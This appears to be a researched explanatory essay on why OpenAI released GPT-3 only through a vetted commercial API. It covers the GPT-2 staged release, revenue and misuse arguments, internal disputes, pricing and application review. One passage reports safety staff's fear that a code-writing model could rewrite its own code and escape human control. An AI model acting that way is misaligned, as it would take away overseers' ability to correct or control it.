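# OpenAI's decision to release GPT-3 only through a gated commercial API

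## How OpenAI released its models before GPT-3, 2015 to May 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in a paper in May 2020. The next month the company began offering GPT-3 as a commercial online service, open only to applicants it had approved, and kept the model itself private. In September 2020 it licensed the underlying technology to Microsoft. For about two years before the 2020 decision, OpenAI's public documents had shown it moving toward restricted access. The decision still looked sudden to many people, because OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit that urged its researchers to publish, and as late as November 2019 it had put the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, online for anyone to download.

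### Downloading a model and querying one

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model without its maker's involvement, and the maker cannot take the weights back once they are on the internet. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on text they choose, for example to make a general model produce fluent product reviews.

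An API, or application programming interface, here means a service that takes text over the internet, runs the model on the provider's computers and returns text. *OpenAI Unveils 175 Billion Parameter GPT-3 Language Model* (Yuan, 2020) described OpenAI's version as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface. Customers never receive the weights. The provider can see what they send, refuse them service, change the model or charge for each use. OpenAI billed by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, which averages about three quarters of an English word.

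A company that offers a model through an API instead of publishing its weights keeps control of the model, and can use that control for good or bad purposes. Whatever the company's motives, outside researchers are worse off with an API because they cannot examine the model's internals and they depend on the provider to keep it running unchanged.

### The founding statement and the Charter

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it presented itself as a non-profit research company with no need to make money for investors. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and any patents would be "shared with the world". Fortune (2015) reprinted the passage the same day. OpenAI committed itself to less than people later remembered. It promised to share any patents, but it only encouraged researchers to publish,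 and it did not promise to release every model it trained.

The founders may also have made safety a condition of broad distribution from the start. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quoted them as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of the statement now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely".

In spring 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short set of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The Charter is undated, but Clark (2018), testifying for OpenAI to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, described it as recently published. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional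 publishing in the future". It expected to share more work on safety, policy and standards instead. Its founders had already discussed becoming less open in a 2016 email. OpenAI specified neither a threshold of danger nor a procedure for deciding what to withhold, so almost any later refusal to publish would be consistent with the Charter.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent text for a page or more. OpenAI released a much smaller version and code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and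 phishing. To justify the decision, it quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild the model and publish it themselves, but it hoped to give the field time to talk about publication. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

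OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in an update that May. It means publishing successively larger versions of a model over months while watching for misuse. MIT Technology Review treated the update as a revision of OpenAI's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, instead dated the staged process from February, though the February announcement contained no schedule for larger versions. The releases were as follows:

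| Month in 2019 | Size of model (weights) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help train detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a detection model |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

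In the meantime, Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the models as outside partners. They received the model under a non-commercial contract, access to the larger versions through a "secure sampling interface", or both. The interface let them generate text without having the weights. OpenAI would offer customers the same arrangement in 2020, but at this stage it was very small in scale and limited to research.

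Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it also reported that Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for a detector working alone. In August it had written that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. In Cornell's survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the last step seemed to add little danger. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to prove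 that it could be done.

Solaiman and colleagues based their finding about misuse largely on watching public forums where people plan disinformation and harassment. They found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly in response to press coverage, but no sign of anyone writing the code. This is decent evidence about amateurs but, as they conceded, weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

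They wrote in their report that getting consistently convincing text out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human supervision, and they expected this difficulty to encourage somebody to build a "public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale". They called that a substantial threat, since easy tools let unskilled people do harm. Seven months later, OpenAI itself opened an API for synthetic text, though users needed approval to access it.

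### The complaint that OpenAI had exaggerated

Many machine-learning researchers thought the February announcement was for show. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat* reported that François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, and others regarded it as fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. In a post collected by Packt Hub, researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that "what you are doing is opposite of open". Researcher Mark Riedl pointed out that withholding the model inflated its reputation and stopped anyone from replicating the result.

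Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, made the case at greater length in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs, lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Because everybody has heard of Photoshop, he argued, it did not ruin society. He also judged GPT-2's writing too incoherent for direct misuse, noting that in OpenAI's showcase story the unicorns had one horn in one phrase and four in the next. Even so, Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. OpenAI did not name a date, and the delay lasted nine months.

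Opinion outside the laboratories was more favourable. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, recalled that people working on AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to set norms early, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The appeal for restraint also persuaded Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2. He had meant to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers.

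The public evidence better supports the critics' view of how dangerous GPT-2 itself was. But OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible, and a delay that does little harm can be reasonable even if the feared misuse never happens. The complaint about replication is harder to answer because it holds whether or not a model is dangerous. It would apply more strongly to GPT-3, because OpenAI never published its weights, whereas it had released the full GPT-2 model after nine months.

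The dispute over GPT-2's release resumed in 2025. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and so had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to learn by deploying systems. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly denied that any part of the 2019 decision rested on a belief in sudden jumps, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and Brundage saw this as the same approach the company now presented as new. He worried that the company's account made caution look foolish and left the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern.

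The 2019 documents mostly support his view. The February announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news, and does not mention AGI. In support of OpenAI's later account, the company did treat GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal for stronger models, since it wrote in 2019 that it expected such concerns to grow. But such a rehearsal makes just as much sense if progress is gradual.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

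OpenAI changed its organisational structure while the argument over GPT-2 was still going on. In 2015 its backers had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions, chiefly in computing power and staff, and that it had created a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money.

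OpenAI called the new form "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit fixed in advance. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. This cap was generous by most standards and would limit returns only if OpenAI succeeded enormously, which was the case its founders had in mind. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company said it would concentrate for the present on developing technology, "not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to pay investors only after it had built safe AGI.

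Four months later OpenAI needed a more immediate source of income. On 22 July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud provider under a multiyear computing partnership. OpenAI (2019) wrote in its own announcement that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for bringing it to market. The licence of September 2020 followed from that plan, but the API fitted it less well, since OpenAI was offering a product within eleven months of the announcement.

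### The GPT-3 paper

On 28 May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million weights, but released none of the eight. The public repository that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), held samples of the model's writing, some test problems and statistics about the data, but no weights and no code for running the model.

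That broke with past practice more than the February 2019 announcement had. With GPT-2, the company had published the smallest version on the first day. The smallest GPT-3 was almost exactly the same size as that model, which had been free to download for fifteen months, so fear of misuse is a weak explanation for withholding the new one.

Brown and colleagues also did not report that the threat had grown since GPT-2. They had kept monitoring the forums and had found less experimentation than in early 2019 and no successful deployments. Threat analysts they consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. Brown and colleagues judged the danger from low- and mid-skilled actors "not immediate" but warned that more reliable models could change this. They described GPT-3's ability to write news articles that people struggled to tell from human work as "a concerning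 milestone".

They were more direct about a practical obstacle, writing that models of this size were "both expensive and inconvenient" to run. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes, far more than the memory of any single graphics processor of the time. Few people could have used a download of the full model, though the smaller versions would not have had this problem. For VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts gigantic GPT-3 language model with 175 billion parameters*, published that week, the reporter asked whether OpenAI would release the full model or one of the smaller ones. A spokesperson declined to comment.

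## June 2020: the private beta and the reasons OpenAI gave

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, OpenAI (2020) announced its API and showed that it meant to sell access to the model and keep the weights. It invited people to apply for access, whether to add the API to an existing product, build a new one or explore what the models could do. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, described the launch as the laboratory's first step into the corporate world.

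### The offer

Customers showed the API what they wanted by starting their text with a few examples. A customer might enter three complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, and then a fourth with the department left blank, and the model would try to continue the pattern. OpenAI called this a way to "program" the model and warned that results depended on how complex the task was. The company also advertised further training on a customer's own examples or on feedback from people who rated the model's answers.

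VentureBeat reported that the service would be free for two months and that OpenAI would admit only "qualified customers". OpenAI named three companies already in the private beta: Algolia, which sells search tools, the study site Quizlet, and Reddit. It also named researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had tested GPT-2's usefulness for extremist propaganda the year before. VentureBeat's longer list of companies that had tried the API before launch included Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, and Casetext, a legal research firm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), Reddit was looking at whether the models could help moderate posts. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) reported that other early users were improving search results and giving feedback on answers to maths problems.

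In July, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" access to selected applicants, with a commercial product planned for later in the year. So the API that OpenAI called a commercial product in June was still a free, supervised trial.

OpenAI threatened to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause). Several newspapers saw irony in the release. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, wrote that OpenAI was renting out a tool it had once considered too dangerous to release. That was not quite right, because the model OpenAI had held back in 2019 was GPT-2, which was public by June 2020.

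OpenAI gave three reasons for not also publishing GPT-3 in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) attached to the announcement. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that smaller organisations could not have used them anyway. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse.

### Paying for research

OpenAI probably wanted the money, since it had said in 2019 that it would need to invest billions. VentureBeat estimated that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million, little more than 1% of Microsoft's $1 billion investment, but OpenAI expected its computing bills to keep growing.

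Still, in July 2019 OpenAI had planned to license technology and avoid the distraction of building a product. The best evidence on what changed comes from Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. An OpenAI employee whom he calls Cameron recalled that the API began around January 2020 as an internal research tool. Staff had noticed that the more colleagues could play with the large models, the more they learned about them. Soon afterwards people began to think that the tool "might be good enough to be like a product". Cameron mentioned the Microsoft agreement at this point, and "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and added that showing OpenAI could earn money helped its relationship with Microsoft.

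This is one anonymous person's memory, but it fits with the announcement, in which OpenAI said that many of its own teams were already using the API. If Cameron is right, OpenAI already had an API and saw that it could sell it, rather than designing one as a safe way to release GPT-3.

The need for revenue explains why OpenAI kept the weights private as well as why it sold access. If OpenAI had published the weights, any large cloud company could have sold the same service with no training costs to recover, and OpenAI would have struggled to charge more than the cost of electricity and machines. This argument is enough to justify closure if one accepts that OpenAI's later research was worth funding in this way, but it does not depend on danger and would equally justify withholding a harmless model.

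### Who could have run GPT-3

OpenAI wrote that the size of its models made it "hard for anyone except larger companies to benefit from the underlying technology". GPT-3's memory requirements support this claim. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the processors running it, and GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor that AI laboratories commonly used at the time, had at most 32 GB of memory, so it would take eleven of them just to hold the weights.

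Those eleven processors would have only 2 GB to spare, and the model also needs working memory. GPT-3 stores two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of its 96 layers for every token of the passage it is processing. At two bytes per number, that is about 4.7 MB per token, or nearly 10 GB for a passage of 2,048 tokens, the longest it could handle. A twelfth processor would make room for about three such passages at once.

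Someone would also have to split the model across these processors and keep it running, which Cameron called "a very rare set of skills". By 2021, Connor Leahy, the student who had replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, was working with EleutherAI, a volunteer group building open models. He told Shevlane that running GPT-3 took hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. People complained to his group that even its own 2.7-billion-weight model was unusable.

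The API let people use GPT-3 who could never have run it themselves. It also suited GPT-3 better than it would have suited GPT-2. Users often had to fine-tune GPT-2 before it did anything interesting, but GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, so a text box gave access to much of what it could do.

This is a good reason to offer an API, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have released them as well. A small business that cannot run GPT-3 loses nothing when a university with a computing cluster can. Withholding the weights shut out the organisations that could have run a model of that size, such as cloud providers, rival laboratories and a few well-equipped universities. Some of them might have run it for small organisations, perhaps more cheaply than OpenAI did. Others would have studied it. Leahy had come to think that GPT-3 should be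 open so that researchers without much money could examine how it worked inside, which nobody can do by reading its output.

Size does not explain why OpenAI didn't release the seven smaller versions. The largest of these had 13 billion weights, which take up 26 GB and fit on a single V100 GPU. The smallest needs a quarter of a gigabyte and would run on an ordinary laptop.

### Taking access back

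OpenAI's concern about misuse was a direct reason not to publish the weights. The company wrote that it "feels inherently safer" to release models through an API and widen access gradually than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access afterwards.

If an API customer turns out to be a spammer, OpenAI can close the account, leaving the spammer with only the text the model has already written. If the spammer has downloaded the weights instead, that copy will keep working even if OpenAI deletes its own, changes the licence and asks websites to take the file down.

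Because OpenAI could correct its mistakes in this way, it could start with its largest model and adjust the rules as it learned. With GPT-2, it had released progressively larger versions because each release was final. Shevlane considers the API a much better tool. OpenAI could see what its customers were producing, but in 2019 it had searched web forums for signs of how people were using GPT-2. It could also judge applications one at a time, whereas withholding a large model blocks good uses along with bad ones. OpenAI said in the FAQ that working with early customers would show it what goes wrong when people use such systems in practice. Business Insider's *Elon Musk-founded OpenAI releases text tool it once called dangerous* quoted that passage a few days after the launch.

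However, OpenAI has to notice misuse before it can withdraw access. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no access to the API, so he found a doctoral student who did and who agreed to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted about one self-help article a day, written almost entirely by GPT-3, and one of them reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped because he had made his point, not because OpenAI intervened. Porr told Shevlane that OpenAI could hardly have known, because there was nothing wrong with the text itself. He deceived readers through where he posted the articles and by not disclosing that GPT-3 had written them.

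A determined customer could also use the API to copy the model, by training another model on large amounts of its output. OpenAI made this harder by setting usage quotas and by showing only the five most likely next tokens unless a customer applied for more. OpenAI also has a financial reason to hesitate before cutting off paying customers. It still has far more control with an API than it would if it published the weights, but it can't reliably stop misuse by switching off access.

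The argument also depends on what other laboratories do. If one of them publishes an equivalent model, the people OpenAI has turned away will use that. Shevlane points out that OpenAI needed everyone who built a comparable model to restrict access too, though it did not need a monopoly. A single unrestricted release could undo the effort. That had happened with GPT-2, when other groups released open copies ahead of OpenAI's staged release within four to seven months. The main protection for GPT-3 was the cost of training a copy. Cameron thought this advantage was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best". A colleague whom Shevlane calls Robin conceded that an open equivalent would undercut OpenAI's rules, above all among the least scrupulous users. The predicted timing was too pessimistic, since nobody had published a model of GPT-3's size by February 2022.

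Leahy's objection was more basic. He thought 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because every other laboratory learned from it that making language models bigger works. Whether this criticism is fair depends on which danger is meant. Keeping the weights private is a reasonable precaution against spam and propaganda, but it does very little to prevent a race to build ever larger models, and OpenAI could not withdraw the paper.

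Concern about misuse could also be enough by itself to justify keeping a model closed, but only while the model was actually dangerous and nobody else was giving away an equivalent. This reason hardly applies to the smallest GPT-3, which was no bigger than a model OpenAI had already given away. OpenAI may have withheld that model to earn revenue, or it may not have seen much reason to publish it.

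### What OpenAI promised at launch and what it added later

The FAQ now on OpenAI's website was updated on 18 September, so relying on it could lead readers to credit OpenAI with more safeguards than it had announced in June 2020. Earlier wording survives elsewhere. VentureBeat quoted several of the answers on launch day, and Gilbane, a technology news site, reposted much of the announcement that month. A blog preserved the full text of OpenAI (2020), including the FAQ, as it stood on 31 July.

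The July and September versions give the three reasons for choosing an API in identical words, and all three appear in VentureBeat's launch-day report. OpenAI did change its answer about how it would prevent misuse.

| What OpenAI said it would do | Earliest dated evidence |
|---|---|
| End access for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing | 11 June |
| Begin with a private beta and broaden access over time | 11 June |
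| End access for "intentional deception" and other uses that cause physical or mental harm | 31 July |
| Vet each beta user individually | 31 July (gone by 18 September) |
| Review every application before it goes live | 18 September |
| Allow only approved kinds of use | 18 September |
| End access for applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users | 18 September |

In July OpenAI vetted people, listed some things they must not do, and said it expected to expand and refine that list. By September customers also needed approval for their applications, and OpenAI talked about expanding the range of uses it could support. An unforeseen use would have been allowed by default under the July wording but needed approval under the September wording.

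In September, OpenAI also explained how it judged risk. It worried most about "open-ended" applications, which let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred applications with a person checking the output, limits on length or topic, filters, or restrictions on who could use them. OpenAI may have been asking customers about these things before it said so publicly, since it could hardly vet users individually without asking what they planned to build. But in June it had publicly committed only to banning a short list of uses and restricting access.

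Researchers got less access than the June announcement might have led them to expect. OpenAI had invited people to help it explore the technology's limits, and it ran a programme to give academics access. By September tens of thousands of people had applied, but OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number" and giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

### Where revenue and caution parted

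Revenue and safety both gave OpenAI a reason to withhold the weights, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered more to the company. Shevlane, who is generally favourable to the API, allows that the whole approach may have come about as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

Caution and commercial interest conflicted over publicity. According to Cameron, OpenAI had GPT-3 for a long time before it published the paper, which it delayed by some months out of concern about a race toward AGI. The researchers then set out to write "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and with few of the samples that would have caught readers' attention. OpenAI published no blog post with it. None of this makes sense for a product, which needs publicity to attract customers.

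The product launch drew more attention to GPT-3 than the paper had. Worldwide Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper came out, once people in the beta had begun to post their results. Shevlane found that the most popular posts on Twitter showed the model writing working software. Anyone worried mainly about spam had little reason to mind the attention, since it did not give anyone access to the weights. But for those who feared a race between laboratories, the launch defeated the purpose of the dull paper, which was to avoid attracting attention.

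OpenAI would also have to weigh revenue against caution when deciding how many customers to admit and what to let them do, though this conflict was mild while the service was small and free.

Commercial interest could also favour releasing a model's weights. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to its board that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a rival company, or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage in July 2026. Altman wrote it more than two years after GPT-3's launch, in a different market, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in June 2020. But by October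 2022 he evidently did not think GPT-3's abilities were too dangerous to give away.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's safety staff were unhappy about the launch. The journalist Karen Hao gives the most detailed account in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). It centers on Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and spoke for the staff most worried about catastrophic risks. Hao reports that Amodei had wanted OpenAI to build the largest language model it could, as fast as it could, and then delay its release, so that the lead over other laboratories would give it time to make the model safe. In the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), she describes his general position as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption".

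The commercial launch, two weeks after the paper, spoiled that plan. OpenAI had already accelerated AI development, and now it was encouraging adoption as well. The plan may never have been realistic, since the paper alone was enough to get other laboratories thinking about scale, but people who had accepted the risks of building GPT-3 on those terms understandably felt cheated.

The safety team also considered the API particularly dangerous because GPT-3 was so good at writing code, according to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book. They thought a program that could write effective code might rewrite its own and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API in June anyway, and the team kept pressing for tighter controls afterwards, mostly without success.

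With GPT-3, this was a remote danger. The model returned text, which did nothing until a person chose to run it, and it had no access to its own weights. The danger was a more reasonable worry about where the technology was heading, but OpenAI did not address it in its public case for the API. The company talked about what bad people might do with GPT-3, and its list of banned uses included nothing about code. OpenAI was promoting the model's ability to write code, since the uses VentureBeat described on launch day included completing a programmer's half-written code.

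Hao adds that code generation, the research on scaling, and the method of training models on human feedback had all started at OpenAI as safety projects. Many of the people most concerned about safety later felt that the company had taken their work and used it for a purpose they opposed, and they blamed Altman.

Much of the quarrel was about Altman. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to individual board members that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting those who disagreed believe they still had a say. The distrust went back at least a year. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about the negotiations with Microsoft. Amodei had insisted on preserving a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close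 to AGI first. In June 2019, with the deal about to close, he found a clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman has said he does not remember this.

These accounts rely heavily on one side of the argument. Hao quotes an unnamed person who left with Amodei, and reports what Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, told people around them. The New Yorker drew on Amodei's own notes. He had been running a competitor, Anthropic, for years by the time either account was published. Shevlane's interviews were done much closer to the events and are calmer. Cameron described researchers who were nervous about attracting attention and colleagues who saw a product, but did not describe any deception. Robin thought of the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

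The objectors Hao describes wanted OpenAI to release GPT-3 more slowly, with tighter control over who used it. Critics outside the company soon complained that OpenAI had not released enough. Publishing the weights would have satisfied many of them but alarmed Amodei's group far more than the API did.

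## How the gate worked, June 2020 to November 2021

OpenAI checked people before they could use GPT-3, and checked what they had built before they could offer it to the public. Between the two checks, developers could experiment fairly freely. After developers launched their products, OpenAI kept monitoring them and could revoke their access.

To illustrate the stages, suppose a small bicycle maker wants a tool on its website that answers customers' questions from its repair manual. A customer asks why the chain slips in top gear, the software finds the right passage in the manual, and GPT-3 turns the passage into an answer. The company and its traffic are made up, but the example combines real prices from October 2020 with real review rules that developers mostly described in 2021.

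### The waiting list

OpenAI did not explain in its launch announcement how it would choose among applicants. Its staff vetted developers by hand before letting them experiment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that developers in supported countries could then sign up and start immediately.

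Two anecdotes from Shevlane suggest that people who were visible online or had contacts at OpenAI could skip the queue, though they don't establish a policy. He saw a researcher complain on Twitter that everybody else seemed to have access, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day for providing it. Shevlane got his own account after asking someone at the company for an interview. People in some countries could not join the queue at all. In March 2022 Shevlane counted 152 supported countries, which did not include China or Russia.

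The bicycle maker knows nobody at OpenAI, so it fills in the application and waits.

### Free access for academics

OpenAI ran a separate programme that gave academics free use of the API. Its early partners were the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. A few months after the launch, the OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron counted more than 15 universities in the programme, some with a senior researcher overseeing ten people on ten projects. The programme included many more academics than OpenAI had worked with on GPT-2, but probably no more than a few hundred people, while tens of thousands had applied.

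OpenAI's application form listed five areas of interest: fairness and representation, robustness, interdisciplinary research, the potential for misuse, and "model exploration", which meant looking for undiscovered abilities. Applicants could suggest others. Cameron said that OpenAI largely let the academics it admitted choose what to research.

In a later version of its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI added interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers internally, to the research it encouraged. This was an odd thing to encourage through an API, because customers could not see the activity of the model's individual layers. Connor Leahy's group, EleutherAI, was training small classifiers on that kind of activity to study its own models. API customers could not search GPT-3's training data either, so when the model did something impressive, they had trouble telling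 whether it had copied the answer.

Academics still learned a good deal from the outside. Using the API, they measured how well GPT-3 did school mathematics, tested how often it repeated common falsehoods, and documented a bias against Muslims. Robin, another of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI, argued that people studying a model's internals did not need the largest one, since so much about small models remained unexplained. That is a fair reason to start with small models, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know why a large model can do things that a small one cannot.

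### Experimenting

A developer admitted from the waiting list could use GPT-3 in two ways. The simpler was the Playground, a web page with a text box and a button, where the user chose the model size, the output length, and a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picked the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picked less likely tokens more often. Developers could also call GPT-3 from their own programs, using a secret key that identified their account.

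At this stage the bicycle maker writes its prompt, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied passage and includes a few sample questions and answers. It can then test the tool with up to five of its mechanics. According to *Going live*, a chapter in a 2021 Packt handbook for developers, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. Developers who exceeded that limit without approval risked losing their API key without warning and possibly being banned permanently.

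OpenAI found it harder to write rules for people who were just playing with the model. Cameron told Shevlane that it was fine to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a research paper, but he would not have wanted someone to put it on a screen in front of a London audience and ask it about Mohammed. He said it was "really hard" to draft legal terms that allowed the first kind of demonstration and banned the second.

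### What it cost from October 2020

OpenAI began charging for the API on 1 October 2020, sixteen weeks after launching it in beta on 11 June. The prices became public about a month earlier, when the independent writer Gwern Branwen posted on Reddit what OpenAI had told its beta users.

| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Cost per 1,000 included tokens | Cost per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
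| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use if that ended sooner | None | Not offered |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Scale | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation |

OpenAI charged for the text a customer sent as well as the text the model wrote. This made teaching the model by example expensive, because the customer had to resend the examples with every request.

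Suppose each request from the bicycle maker contains 850 tokens of instructions, examples and manual, plus 50 tokens of question, and the model replies with 100. At 1,000 tokens per answer and 200 questions a day, the tool uses 6 million tokens in a 30-day month. The free plan would cover only the first 100 questions, or half a day's use. The Create plan would cost $420, with $100 for the first 2 million tokens and $320 for the other 4 million. The Build plan would cost $400 and leave 4 million tokens unused. The company would therefore choose Build and pay about 6.7 cents per answer, a tenth of it for the model's reply and the rest for the text sent with each request.

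The pricing was affordable for a company with products to sell, but a bigger problem for people running popular free websites. Synced's *Is OpenAI's GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* quoted Murat Ayfer, who had built PhilosopherAI, a site that generated philosophical arguments on request. He estimated that it had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks and that he would owe at least $4,000 a month. At the Build plan's rates, 400 million tokens cost $23,800, so his figure makes sense only if he expected a large discount.

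Mark Riedl, who had criticised the handling of GPT-2, thought the prices pushed startups to find income or capital early and favoured established companies, though he noted that OpenAI seemed willing to make deals. The Next Web expected the prices to exclude most hobbyists after their free trial. It quoted Jay Alammar, a machine-learning instructor and investor, who thought OpenAI could charge what it liked for now because it had no competitors yet.

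Researchers complained most about the price when they needed to repeat large experiments. A test of 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each would use up the $400 plan in a single run, and researchers usually run a test more than once. OpenAI's main response was its academic programme. Most applicants did not get in, but the programme could be generous to those who did. Cameron told Shevlane that one group became the API's third-biggest user for a couple of weeks, without paying, until OpenAI had to talk to them about the cost.

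Quotas, rather than money, held some researchers back. A researcher whom Shevlane calls Frankie described a student rationing her experiments until their monthly quota reset. Frankie would have preferred OpenAI to let academics buy as much use as their grants allowed. OpenAI had reasons besides cost to refuse unlimited use, because a quota also made it harder to misuse the model on a large scale or to train a copy on its output.

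### The production review

The bicycle maker now wants a sixth user, so it needs OpenAI's approval. By September 2020 OpenAI had published the questions its reviewers asked about an application: whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the users would be.

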